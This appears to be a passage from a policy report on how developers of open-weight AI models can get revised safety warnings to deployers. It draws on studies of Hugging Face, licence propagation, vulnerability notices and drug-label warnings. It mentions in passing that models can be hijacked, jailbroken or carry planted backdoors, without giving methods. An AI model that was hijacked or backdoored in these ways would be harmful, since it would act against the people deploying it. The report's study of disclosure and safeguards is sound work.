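Outsiders also have a limited way to warn deployers. According to Hugging Face, anyone can submit a model's score on a supported benchmark, and the score appears on the model's page with a "community" badge. A poor score on a safety benchmark could alert a deployer who knew how to interpret it, but it would come without advice.

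### Discussions and gated access

Hugging Face notifies people who follow a model owner's account when somebody starts a discussion about the model. A direct edit to the README does not start a discussion, so a developer who changes a warning that way should also start one to alert followers. The owner can pin the discussion so that later visitors see it too.

The audience shrinks quickly, however. For *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) collected the discussions and proposed edits for 1.12 million Hugging Face models between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 8.5% of the models had any. Activity on a model lasted 43 days on average and involved about two people. Even among models with at least 100 days of activity, participation fell steeply over roughly the first 50 days, and it fell more for models with larger communities. Users of Apple's MLX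 software, for example, moved together from each new release to the next.

A developer who posts a warning a year after release will therefore find few people still discussing the model. But Choksi and colleagues did not measure use, and a company may run a model for years without posting about it. People do use discussions to get models working. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) counted 61 questions or problems about calling a model from code and 60 about deploying one. Many deployers may visit the page during setup and not return.

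Gated access gives a developer something close to a mailing list, because users must apply before they can download the model. Hugging Face recommends gating for models with dual-use concerns, which could help with both legitimate and harmful work. *Smarter Rate Limit Handling*, a set of release notes from December 2025, mentions a command that lists all the applicants an owner has accepted. The owner could notify each of them directly, although the person who applied may have left the company by then.

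Gating also pushes some users toward unofficial copies. Meta required people to provide personal information and accept its terms before downloading Llama 3. Choksi and colleagues found a thread with 53 responses about rejected requests, in which many people were frustrated at being refused. Some users pointed others to copies of the weights uploaded elsewhere. Meta could have emailed a warning to the people it accepted, but had no addresses for those who took the unofficial copies.

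### Warnings on derivatives' cards

Makers of derivatives generally write much shorter model cards than the developers of the original models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared the cards of parent models on Hugging Face with those of the models derived from them. On average, the derivative's card was about 5,000 characters shorter and half as long. About 30% of derivatives' cards contained the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared on the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not on those of merges or quantized copies, so they probably came from fine-tuning software.

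A program that writes a model card during fine-tuning can record the training settings, but it has no information about what the parent model's developer later learned about hijacking or biased answers. Even if the derivative's maker copies the parent's warnings by hand, they normally do so once, on the day of upload. If the parent's developer adds a warning six months later, nothing on Hugging Face copies it to the derivative's card.

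The missing 5,000 characters may not have contained warnings. A parent's card may include long tables of benchmark results that would be wrong for the child, and a child's card can be short because it links to the parent's. The study also looked at the cards only once, so it could not show whether makers of derivatives followed later changes to the parent's card. To test that, researchers would need to find parents whose cards had gained a warning and check their children's cards a few months later.

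Family trees also show how hard it is to pass a warning from one generation of models to the next. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 known derivatives over several generations. IBM could have used the base_model links to find the 18 made directly from its model, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. The other 128 descended from two of the fine-tunes. If the makers of those two ignored IBM's message, it would not reach the makers of later generations unless IBM traced those models itself through the same links.

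Many people download derivatives instead of originals. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models received 21% of downloads, models with further pretraining 16%, and quantized models 4%. Another 7% went to models that had been modified at least twice. Some of the derivatives probably came from the original developers, who often publish a base model and a fine-tuned chat version together and can update both cards. The models modified at least twice are more worrying, because a warning for their users may have to pass through two or more independent makers.

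### What happens to licences along the same chain

Licences are a useful comparison because they should be passed on more reliably than warnings. They are legally binding, and Hugging Face has a standard field for them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that parent and child models had different licences in 15% of about 320,000 pairs. The changes were usually from restrictive licences to more permissive ones, sometimes against the parent's terms. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Derivatives that changed the licence most often adopted Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's restrictions on use.

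Licence terms are lost much more often when a model goes into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model on Hugging Face to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI-specific licences, which often forbid uses such as surveillance, survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Among 321 applications that used the code-writing model StarCoder and declared a licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), an earlier audit by many of the same researchers, found that 35.5% of steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

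These figures may overstate how many people ignored the terms. An application's licence covers its own code, so its makers could follow the model's licence while choosing a different one for their program, and the 2026 study compared only the licence labels. Even so, a deployer who relied on the application's label would not learn about the model's restrictions. The study could also trace only models whose developers had declared their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

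Another result suggests that tools help licence terms survive. Copyleft licences, which require derived works to keep the same terms, survived 39% of the steps from model to application, over nine times the rate for AI licences. Jewitt and colleagues note that programmers have had decades of tool support for copyleft. Standard compliance tools track software licences through the list of packages a program uses, so they miss models, which normally appear only as a name somewhere in the code. No existing tool alerts an application's developers that they have inherited a model's restrictions.

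Some developers could require makers of derivatives to copy new warnings. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models had permissive licences, so most developers would first have to adopt stricter terms. The StarCoder figures suggest that many people would still overlook the requirement.

Jewitt and colleagues searched public code for applications that loaded particular models and found 1,656 that used one small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. A developer could run the same search and post a warning to each project. The search would miss private code, but the warnings would reach some people who had never visited the model's page.

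### Inventories and advisories for machines

Most programs come with a list of the packages they use. A scanner compares that list with a database of known vulnerabilities and alerts the maintainers to any match, so software companies rarely rely on customers to revisit a web page. An equivalent for models would need an inventory of the models a company runs, advisories that identify the affected models, and a tool to compare the two. As of 2026, each part exists, at least as a prototype, but nobody appears to have combined them into a working service for warnings about model behavior.

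The inventory could be an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets, licences and other components in an AI system. Standard formats and free tools already exist. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a tool from the security organisation OWASP to generate bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The bills averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. Only 16.7% had an entry for technical limitations and 9.8% for a safety-risk assessment. None had an entry for intended use.

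Many model cards describe intended uses, so the complete absence of this entry probably reflects what the tool can extract more than what developers wrote. A company that reads only the bill will miss information on the card, and it will miss later changes unless it generates the bill again. A bill of materials is therefore a poor place to read warnings, but it is a good record of which models a company runs, and the company needs that record to match any advisory to its own systems.

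An advisory could identify a model by the hashes of its weight files. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. A scanner could use the hashes to recognise an exact copy on a mirror or a private computer, even if someone had renamed the files, and it would not have to tell the developer who had the copy. But fine-tuning, quantizing or saving the same weights in another format changes the hashes. They would therefore miss most derivatives, which need a record of the models they were made from. Casper and colleagues list tracing models to their origins as an open technical problem for open-weight models.

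*Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) proposes a way to produce advisories from AI bills of materials, using two existing software formats. The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) makes advisories machine-readable. In a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a supplier can declare that its product is affected, not affected, fixed or still under investigation. VEX would suit derivatives particularly well. The maker of a fine-tune could test for the parent model's flaw and publish "not affected", and deployers could then distinguish that fine-tune from one whose maker had not responded.

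Signatures could prove who wrote a card. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a prototype that produces a signed bill of materials during training, with hashes of the files involved. Erfan and colleagues also describe Laminator, a research system that uses special hardware to produce cards whose claims others can verify. These systems make documentation harder to forge or alter, but they do not by themselves keep it current, because an outdated card still has a valid signature. A deployer would also need an expiry date, or a public log showing whether the developer had issued a newer version.

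### Identifiers for flaws in models

The CVE Program gives publicly known software vulnerabilities standard identifiers, which companies and scanners use to refer to the same problem. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, forbid the organisations that assign identifiers from deciding whether to assign one solely on the basis that a product uses AI. Some other rules would suit open-weight models well. The organisations should assign an identifier even if no fix exists, and should update the record when important information changes. Vulnerabilities in products that no longer receive fixes can also have identifiers.

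A supplier also can't keep a public vulnerability off the list by ignoring it. If the organisation responsible for a product refuses to assign an identifier or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme must decide whether the vulnerability exists and, if it does, have another organisation assign the identifier. Developers have much more control over their model cards, since they can leave a proposed edit unanswered indefinitely.

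But CVE identifiers cover only security vulnerabilities, so they would not help with a model that gives biased lending advice. The CVE rules also advise against assigning one merely because someone has bypassed an "inherently imperfect" detection method or safeguard, which could rule out many jailbreaks. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations, though OpenAI assigns identifiers for security flaws in the software it distributes.

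NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should rarely have CVE identifiers. NVIDIA thinks most attacks exploit either the normal behaviour of machine learning or weaknesses in the surrounding application, so an identifier for each model would only repeat that all models are open to the same attacks, without giving anyone something to fix. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for weights in which an attacker has planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

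This argument is persuasive for weaknesses that all models share to a similar degree. It is less persuasive for the hijacking results on DeepSeek's R1-0528, which distinguish that model from others and give deployers something they can act on. Still, a CVE record normally lists a version as affected or unaffected, so it is awkward for describing a difference in rates. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined AI-related entries from 2021 to 2025 because it was unclear whether the CVE programme could adequately capture AI-related problems.

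An identifier also does not ensure that a warning reaches deployers. The rules require each record to name at least one affected product, using details such as its supplier, name and version. A scanner searching for "DeepSeek R1-0528" would miss a fine-tune with a different name unless the deployer's inventory also listed the parent model.

### Alerts in download tools

A message in the download tool could reach people who never open the model's page. npm, the standard tool for installing JavaScript packages, already prints a message when someone installs a package that its maintainer has marked as outdated. Hugging Face has most of what it would need to do something similar, since its download library can now print warnings sent by the server, according to *Smarter Rate Limit Handling*. Hugging Face does not appear to have used this feature for hazards in models, but it could let repository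 owners write a short safety notice for the server to send with each download.

Such a notice would reach someone who loads the model by name in code. It could even reach someone who has pinned an old version, because the text would come from the server instead of the stored card. Hugging Face could also use the base_model field to send the notice to people downloading known derivatives, and state in it whether anyone had tested the derivative for the flaw.

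However, many downloads happen inside automated systems, where the message would go into a log that may go unread. People with older versions of the library would not see it, nor would anyone whose program loads a saved copy of the model without contacting Hugging Face.

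## Whether warnings change what developers and deployers do

No published experiment appears to have measured whether deployers add safeguards after a developer revises the warnings in a model card. The closest AI studies counted downloads, asked people how they use documentation, or watched engineers work with it. Software security has better evidence, because researchers have emailed warnings to randomly chosen system operators and then scanned their machines to see who had fixed the problem. Those operators, much like deployers of open-weight models, are technically trained and run code that somebody else wrote.

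### Better model cards and downloads

In November 2022, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular Hugging Face models that had either no card or one of at most 100 words. The new cards averaged about 600 words, and each took about 40 minutes to write. The team uploaded 26 of them in one week and 16 the next, then compared each model's weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

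The second group was necessary because downloads rise and fall for reasons unrelated to documentation. If the whole platform grew by 5% that month, a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the new cards with that growth. The difference-in-differences method removes it by subtracting the change in the control group from the change in the treated group:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

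If downloads rose by 12% for the models given new cards and 5% for the controls, the estimated effect would be seven percentage points. The method assumes that downloads would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the new cards. Liang and colleagues first divided each model's downloads by its earlier average, so that a few very popular models would not dominate the result.

The results differed between the two batches. In the first, downloads rose by 2.2% for the treated models and 2.4% for the controls, so the cards had no apparent effect. In the second, downloads of the treated models rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the controls did not change significantly. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within the three weeks after both uploads,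 and should have reduced downloads of the control models too. The second batch had only 16 models, so a few that happened to become popular could have produced much of the increase.

Even a reliable rise in downloads would not be evidence of safer use. A detailed card normally explains how to run a model as well as what its limits are, so it may attract people who could not get the model working before. A successful warning might reduce downloads by persuading some people that the model was wrong for their purpose, or it might leave downloads unchanged while deployers added filters. The experiment also tested a first proper card, whereas a revised disclosure adds a new warning to a card that people may already have read.

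Larger surveys have similar limits. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer model cards and more code examples. But popularity may lead to better documentation, since the makers of a widely used model have more reason to write it. The comparison covered 31 features, none of which was a section on risks or limitations. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) scored cards by how many words they shared with a proposed standard template. The rank correlation between this score and downloads was about 0.3 in two small, mixed samples and close to zero among the most downloaded models.

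### How people choose models and use their cards

*PTMPicker* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes how an application developer typically finds a model on Hugging Face. The developer picks one of 44 task categories, sorts the results by something like downloads or likes, and reads the cards one by one. This is the researchers' own account, not a measurement. If it is right, developers use popularity to choose which models to look at before they see any warnings, and a new hazard would not move a model down the list.

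Liu and colleagues built a model search tool that considers requirements such as licence terms and bias. In a test with 100 artificial requests, it placed a suitable model in the top ten 85% of the time. A tool like this could take new warnings into account if it regularly reread model cards. This would help people choosing a model but not those already running one.

Some users do not read the model card. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people in the United States and Europe who had documented generative models on open platforms. One complained that with model cards "you literally have to read a full, a very long page". Another said that users of his model often skipped the documentation and asked him on Discord, a chat service, what the model did and whether they needed to know anything else.

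Two interviewees had put considerable effort into documenting bias and limitations. One never received feedback on that section, and the other found that people approved of it but did not think it necessary. Lack of feedback is weak evidence that nobody used the warnings, because a deployer who reads one and adds a filter has little reason to tell the developer. But Tang and colleagues found that such experiences strengthened developers' belief that this work had little value. Other interviewees had commercial reasons to leave out risks, and one asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. Developers who never hear from readers may therefore write fewer warnings, even if some readers act on them.

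Clearer model cards might help. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) tried out cards that let readers test a model on their own sentences and see how it performed on different groups of examples. They interviewed ten experts, then 20 analysts who used models at work without formal training in machine learning. Several experts thought the standard cards had too much jargon, and one wanted an explanation of why the results mattered. Crisan and colleagues concluded that plain wording, visual cues and prominent warnings could help non-experts, and that a card should encourage some scepticism about the model. Participants gave their opinions of the designs, so the study cannot establish whether a better card leads to a safer product.

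The best experiment on how AI engineers use documentation concerned datasheets, which describe training data much as model cards describe models. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 engineers a set of photographs and a request from a fictional chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted to detect faces on its cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd had deliberately chosen photographs mostly of white men. She gave 11 randomly chosen engineers a datasheet and asked all 23 to think aloud for about 25 minutes while planning what to do.

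Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before Boyd asked any questions, compared with four of the 12 without one. The result is promising, but with so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the datasheet about 15% of the time. Four engineers raised their first concern while reading the datasheet, which makes it more plausible that the document helped. One engineer never opened it and did not mention an ethical problem even when Boyd asked directly. Another read all of it but jokingly dismissed much of it as irrelevant to the task.

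These engineers received the document at the start of a project and had time set aside to consider it. Someone already running a model would have to notice a new warning while doing other work, and might have to change a finished product. Boyd also recorded what the engineers noticed and planned, not what they would have built.

### The Heartbleed notifications

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites use. It let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. The flaw was disclosed on 7 April 2014 and received worldwide publicity, and a patch was available at once. Many operators installed the patch in the first two weeks, but patching then slowed sharply. *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019) describes an experiment in which Li and other researchers contacted operators who had not yet fixed their machines.

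The researchers scanned the internet and identified 4,648 contact addresses responsible for about 213,000 vulnerable machines. They left out devices such as routers, which many operators could not patch. They emailed a random half of the contacts on 28 April and the other half on 7 May. Each email listed the recipient's vulnerable machines and linked to a recovery guide. The table gives the share of contacts that had patched at least one machine before the second group received its email.

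| Time since the first emails | Notified | Not yet notified |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, the emails had raised the share that had begun patching by 12.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 47%. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the emails with the full 39.5% that had begun patching, about three times the real effect. Anyone who emails a warning about a model and then counts the deployers who add a filter could make the same mistake. The control group caught up after receiving its own emails, and about 57% of both groups had begun patching within a couple of weeks.

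The researchers also surveyed operators who had replied positively. All 17 who answered already knew about Heartbleed and had tried to deal with it. Most of those who explained why some machines were still vulnerable said they had missed them in their own scans or did not control them directly. For these operators, the useful part of the email was probably the list of vulnerable machines. A company that has heard about a flaw in a model may likewise need help finding which of its products contain that model.

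Over three-quarters of the contacts never replied to the emails, but 59% of those who didn't reply had begun patching after three weeks. The developers Tang and colleagues interviewed should therefore be careful about treating silence as indifference.

### Notices about problems with no simple patch

Heartbleed was a favourable case because operators knew about the danger and could install a patch. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You’ve Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of organisations about three less famous problems:

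- industrial control equipment that anyone on the internet could reach
- servers with looser firewall rules for the newer system of internet addresses, IPv6, than for the older one
- misconfigured servers that attackers were using to enlarge floods of traffic against other sites

The usual remedy for the first two problems was to change a setting or block outside access. They are a better comparison than Heartbleed for a weakness in an open-weight model, because a deployer may have to manage such a weakness by changing the system around the model.

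The most effective notices were detailed emails in English, sent directly to the operators. According to Li, after two weeks their recipients were 2.4 times as likely as the control group to have fixed a firewall problem and three times as likely to have protected industrial equipment. But even with the best notice, no more than 18% of recipients fixed anything, so the gain over the control group was at most about 12 percentage points. The notices had no significant effect on the third problem, perhaps because earlier campaigns had already reached the operators who were willing to act.

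The firewall result is less certain than the others because the study had no true control group. Other researchers were about to publish the problem, so the team felt obliged to notify everyone. As a baseline, the team used the rate at which operators had fixed their firewalls before the emails.

Detailed emails explained how the researchers had found the problem, what the danger was and what the operator could do about it. After two days, they had been about 55% more effective than short emails, though the gap later narrowed. Some short emails linked to a web page with the same information, but fewer than 40% of the contacts who visited the page went on to fix anything. The general disclaimers that Chae and colleagues criticise in model cards are more like the short emails than the detailed ones.

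Warnings worked less well when sent through intermediaries. Two days after the firewall notices, 9.8% of contacts who had received a detailed email directly had acted. The figure was 3.1% when the researchers asked national computer emergency teams to pass on the warning, and 1.4% when they asked the American team to distribute it. One national team told the researchers that it had heard nothing from the American team. Cloud companies could also fail to pass on a developer's warning about a model, so developers should ask them to confirm that they have forwarded it.

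Many notices never reach the right person. In a separate 2016 campaign about flaws in web applications, only 2,064 of 35,832 reports (5.8%) got through. When an application's owner read a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%. At those rates, 100 reports would lead to about two fixes. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Didn’t You Hear Me?*, investigated why such campaigns achieve so little by contacting the operators of more than 24,000 domains. Spam filters stopped some messages, some recipients did not trust the messages they received, and others hesitated to fix a flaw even after learning about it. Phone calls and social media were no more promising than email.

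Warnings seem to work better when the recipient already has a relationship with the sender. Li also analysed 760,935 website hijackings that Google detected in 2014 and 2015. Google warned visitors through browsers or search results, and sent direct alerts to some owners who had registered with its Search Console service. Among sites that triggered browser warnings, 82.4% of the owners who received these alerts cleaned up their sites, compared with 54.6% of those who had not registered. For sites with only a search warning, the figures were 76.8% and 43.4%. Google did not assign the alerts at random, and owners who register probably take better care of their sites, so the alerts may not explain the whole gap. Still, the comparison supports asking users to register before they download a model if the developer intends to send them warnings.

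The same data suggest that people need a fix they can manage. About half of the sites with an infection in a single directory were clean within 27 days. When attackers had secretly redirected visitors to another site, which is harder for an owner to detect, only 12% of sites recovered within 60 days.

Stronger pressure can raise the response further. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied an internet provider that moved customers with vulnerable devices to a restricted network until they dealt with the problem. The problem disappeared for 87% of these customers and 76% of those who only received an email. It also disappeared for more than half of those who received nothing, partly because some vulnerable devices were online only briefly. A company that hosts an open-weight model could restrict risky uses until its customers acknowledged a warning, but nobody can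 do this for a copy on a private computer.

### Alerts about vulnerable packages

Some tools that alert programmers to vulnerable dependencies (outside packages their programs need) also prepare the fix. GitHub's Dependabot, for example, can open a pull request (a proposed code change) that replaces a vulnerable package with a safe version. Alfadel and colleagues (2021) found that JavaScript projects had accepted about 65% of Dependabot's security pull requests, often within a day. These projects had active maintainers and were already receiving the requests, so the figure does not apply to software in general.

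Too many alerts can make developers less likely to act on them. Mirhosseini and Parnin (2017) studied 7,470 GitHub projects and found that those receiving automatic pull requests upgraded their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without such tools. But the projects accepted only about a third of the requests, and many developers felt overwhelmed by them. Most of the requests concerned outdated packages rather than known vulnerabilities, which may explain why developers accepted a smaller share than in the later study.

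People also keep downloading packages with famous flaws. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a critical vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used Java logging package. Almost three years later, 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, according to a 2024 report by Sonatype, which runs the main repository for Java packages. Sonatype also found that a fixed version already existed for 95% of the vulnerable packages downloaded. Many of these downloads probably came from automated systems that nobody had updated.

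The most important difference between the two fields is that a software flaw usually has a patch, and a good patch removes the flaw while leaving the rest of the program working as before. Someone who learns that a model is easy to hijack may have to choose between a filter that also blocks legitimate requests, an agent with fewer permissions, and a new model that requires fresh testing. Each option is more burdensome than installing a patch and may not fully solve the problem. Outsiders could also scan for Heartbleed and remind operators who had not acted, but they usually can't tell whether a company has put a filter in front of its model.

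Deployers will therefore probably respond less to a model warning than operators did to Heartbleed. The response to the firewall and industrial notices is a more realistic guide, and even those notices named particular machines and gave specific instructions. Some model risks have easy remedies, such as removing an agent's permission to send email when it does not need it. Developers could imitate Dependabot by supplying a tested filter or a safer configuration with the warning, so that deployers have less work.

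### The case against mandated disclosure

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2011) argues that laws requiring companies to inform people rarely achieve their purpose. Such a law can work only if legislators choose the right information, companies present it properly, and the recipients read it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Legislators consider each disclosure separately, but people receive far too many to study them all. Shortening the disclosures does not solve this, because a complicated choice remains complicated and a summary has to leave things out.

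Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think disclosure does harm. It looks cheap and offends few people, so legislators may choose it over measures that would work better. It can also protect a company that has technically informed its customers. By the same argument, a duty to revise model cards would let developers and governments appear to manage a risk they have left in place.

Evidence on software licences supports the claim that people do not read disclosures. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. Most of those who did spent too little time on it to have read more than a small part.

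One reply is that deployers are not ordinary consumers. Many are engineers who can understand a test result, and their employers may be liable if a product causes harm. Deployers also make decisions for other people, so if one engineer reads a warning and restricts an agent's permissions, thousands of customers can benefit without reading it.

The software experiments only partly support this reply. System operators are experts too, and the direct notices caused more of them to act, which is evidence against the claim that disclosure never works. But most recipients of the 2016 notices fixed nothing, and all the operators who answered the Heartbleed survey had already known about the flaw. They had overlooked machines, lacked control over them, or had other work to do, and lack of expertise was evidently not their main obstacle. Deployers of models will have similar problems, and some are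 not experts, as Crisan and colleagues recognised when they designed cards for analysts without machine learning training.

The successful notices were also more like advice than like the disclosures that Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticise, because each went to a particular organisation, identified its vulnerable systems and explained what to do. A new paragraph in a model card does none of this. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is therefore much more persuasive against relying on edited cards than against sending known deployers a specific warning with instructions.

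### A trial of warnings to deployers

A randomised trial could measure whether a new warning leads deployers to add safeguards. Researchers could revise the public model card for everyone and randomly choose which deployers also receive a direct notice. This would measure the additional effect of the notice, but not the effect of the revised card, because all the deployers could read it. Measuring the card's effect would require a platform that could show different versions to different visitors.

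Participants could be organisations that registered to download a model or that ran it through a cloud company. Researchers should choose a hazard with a clear remedy, such as a hijacking attack that deployers can limit by requiring human approval before an agent sends messages. They would exclude organisations that already had the safeguard, then randomly assign the rest to receive either the card alone or the card plus a notice. Randomising whole organisations rather than individuals would prevent people who received the notice from forwarding it to colleagues in the other group.

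The main outcome should be whether the safeguard was in place after, say, 30 days. A cloud company could check whether its customers had changed the relevant setting. For models on private machines, organisations could agree in advance to let researchers send harmless test attacks at unannounced times. A survey would be a poor substitute, because people may claim to have acted when they didn't, and those who did nothing are less likely to answer. The analysis should keep every organisation in its assigned group, even if nobody there opened the notice, because a warning's effectiveness depends partly on whether it reaches people.

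Suppose 10% of deployers would add the safeguard after the card changed, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 15%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (80% power), the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85] / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680

The first bracket contains the standard values for the significance level and the power. The required number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

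| Adds the safeguard with the card alone | With the card and a notice | Deployers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |

A rise from 10% to 15% is a reasonable target. The relative increase is smaller than the best notices achieved for firewalls and industrial equipment, but changing an AI system costs more. If a fifth of the organisations stopped using the model or withdrew before the final check, researchers would need to recruit about 850 for each group. Few developers know of 1,700 organisations running one of their models, so the trial would probably need a large cloud company's help.

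Withholding a warning about a serious danger would be unethical. As in the Heartbleed experiment, researchers could notify the second group after a short delay, and they should end the delay immediately if attacks begin. A short delay would be easier to justify for a moderate hazard than for one that could kill people. The delay would also limit the main comparison to early responses, so the trial could miss some of the effect if deployers needed more than 30 days to rebuild a system.

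Researchers should also record the drawbacks of the changes deployers make. Some might add a filter that blocks many harmless requests, or switch to a model with the same weakness. Researchers could test the new systems with the original attack to see whether the precautions worked. They would need a much larger trial to find out whether fewer people came to harm, because serious incidents are rare and many deployers would have none even without a warning.

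## What revised drug warnings did to prescribing and health

Drug warnings usually reduce prescribing, but the average reduction is modest and the effect varies widely between warnings. There is much less evidence that warnings improve patients' health. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy (2019), which worked with FDA on how to study label changes, noted that the impact of these changes on doctors, patients and rates of harm is often unclear. Researchers still know far more about drug warnings than about model cards, because pharmacies and insurers record who receives each drug.

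Regulators normally warn every doctor at once, which leaves no control group like the one in the Heartbleed experiment. Researchers therefore tend to compare prescribing and health before and after the warning.

### Measuring the effect of a warning

In an interrupted time series study, researchers follow an outcome, such as the share of patients taking a drug, for a long period before and after a warning. They fit a line to the earlier figures, extend it past the date of the warning, and compare it with what happened. The usual model is:

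outcome = a + (b × t) + (c × W) + (d × k)

Here t is the number of months or quarters since the study began, W is 0 before the warning and 1 afterwards, and k is the time since the warning. The model estimates the starting level (a), the trend before the warning (b), the immediate change in level (c) and the change in trend (d). The estimated effect k months or quarters after the warning is c + (d × k).

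*Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) used this method to compare two warnings about antipsychotic drugs for people with dementia. Doctors often prescribe these drugs to control behaviour such as agitation, although they have limited benefit and increase the risk of stroke and death. The study covered patients aged 65 and over at 87 Scottish general practices from 2001 to 2011.

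In March 2004 the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, sent all health professionals a letter marked "Urgent message", advising them not to use risperidone or olanzapine for the behavioural symptoms of dementia and to review patients already taking drugs of this type. In March 2009 the MHRA extended the warning to all antipsychotics, but mainly through a bulletin with limited circulation. This time it urged caution in starting treatment and did not ask doctors to review existing patients. The table shows the results in percentage points, and its last row applies the formula four quarters after each warning.

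| | 2004 letter | 2009 bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Trend before the warning, per quarter | +0.61 | +0.07 |
| Immediate change | −5.94 | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Change in trend, per quarter | −0.54 | −0.51 |
| Estimated effect after one year | −8.1 | −2.0 |

After the 2004 letter, more patients stopped taking antipsychotics and fewer started. After the 2009 bulletin, fewer started but there was no sign that more stopped. Both patterns match the advice doctors had received, which is good evidence that they responded to its content. But the letter was both more specific and more widely distributed than the bulletin, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. Other bodies also issued guidance on antipsychotics around 2009, so the bulletin may not have caused all of the later decline.

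The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed prescribing at the same time. This is often doubtful, because regulators tend to act after a scientific paper or press coverage has already alarmed doctors. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* describes a diabetes drug whose use peaked in May 2007 and had dropped substantially by October, before the official warning came in November. The researchers could not tell whether the warning had any additional effect.

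A control group, such as a similar drug or a country without the warning, can rule out some other explanations for a change in prescribing, but not an event that affected only the drug with the warning. A study of model cards would have the same difficulty, since a flaw usually becomes public through a paper or news story before the developer edits the card.

### The average effect

*Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011) reviewed 49 American studies and found that doctors' responses depended on what the FDA had asked them to do. Advice to monitor patients more closely had no large or lasting effect. Advice against prescribing two drugs together worked gradually, mostly after more than a year or after repeated warnings. When the FDA warned against using a drug in one group of patients, prescribing often fell in other groups too.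 Doctors were more likely to change what they prescribed to new patients than to existing ones.

Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing*, reviewed 40 studies of 25 British warnings. They reanalysed the data from 24 of these studies, using the same interrupted time series method for each. The table gives the average change in prescribing of the drug after 12 months, compared with the trend before the warning.

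| Action or delivery | Change in prescribing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drug withdrawn from the market | −78% | −60% to −96% |
| Approved uses changed or restricted | −34% | −12% to −55% |
| Doctors told of a risk without a specific instruction | −11% | −8% to −15% |
| Letter sent directly to health professionals | −47% | −27% to −68% |
| Drug bulletin | −13% | −6% to −20% |

Most new warnings in model cards would resemble the third row, because they describe a risk without requiring readers to act. Even 11% may be too high as an average, because published studies concentrate on a few controversial drugs and researchers may be less likely to publish a study that found no effect. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* also notes that studies with better methods tend to find smaller or mixed effects.

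Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, tried to avoid these problems. They chose 24 warnings from Canada, Denmark, the UK and the United States by fixed criteria and measured the effects themselves instead of collecting published results. They excluded warnings that came within six months of another event likely to affect prescribing. They compared each drug's use with its use in a country that had not issued the warning, or with its use in an earlier period.

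For the 20 warnings that did not concern doses, prescribing fell by an average of 5.8% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 10.9%). It fell by more than 5% after eight of them, and by more than 10% after five of those eight. The sample included only one major restriction on a drug's use, which partly explains why the average fall was so much smaller than in the British review. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to the effect of an ordinary warning.

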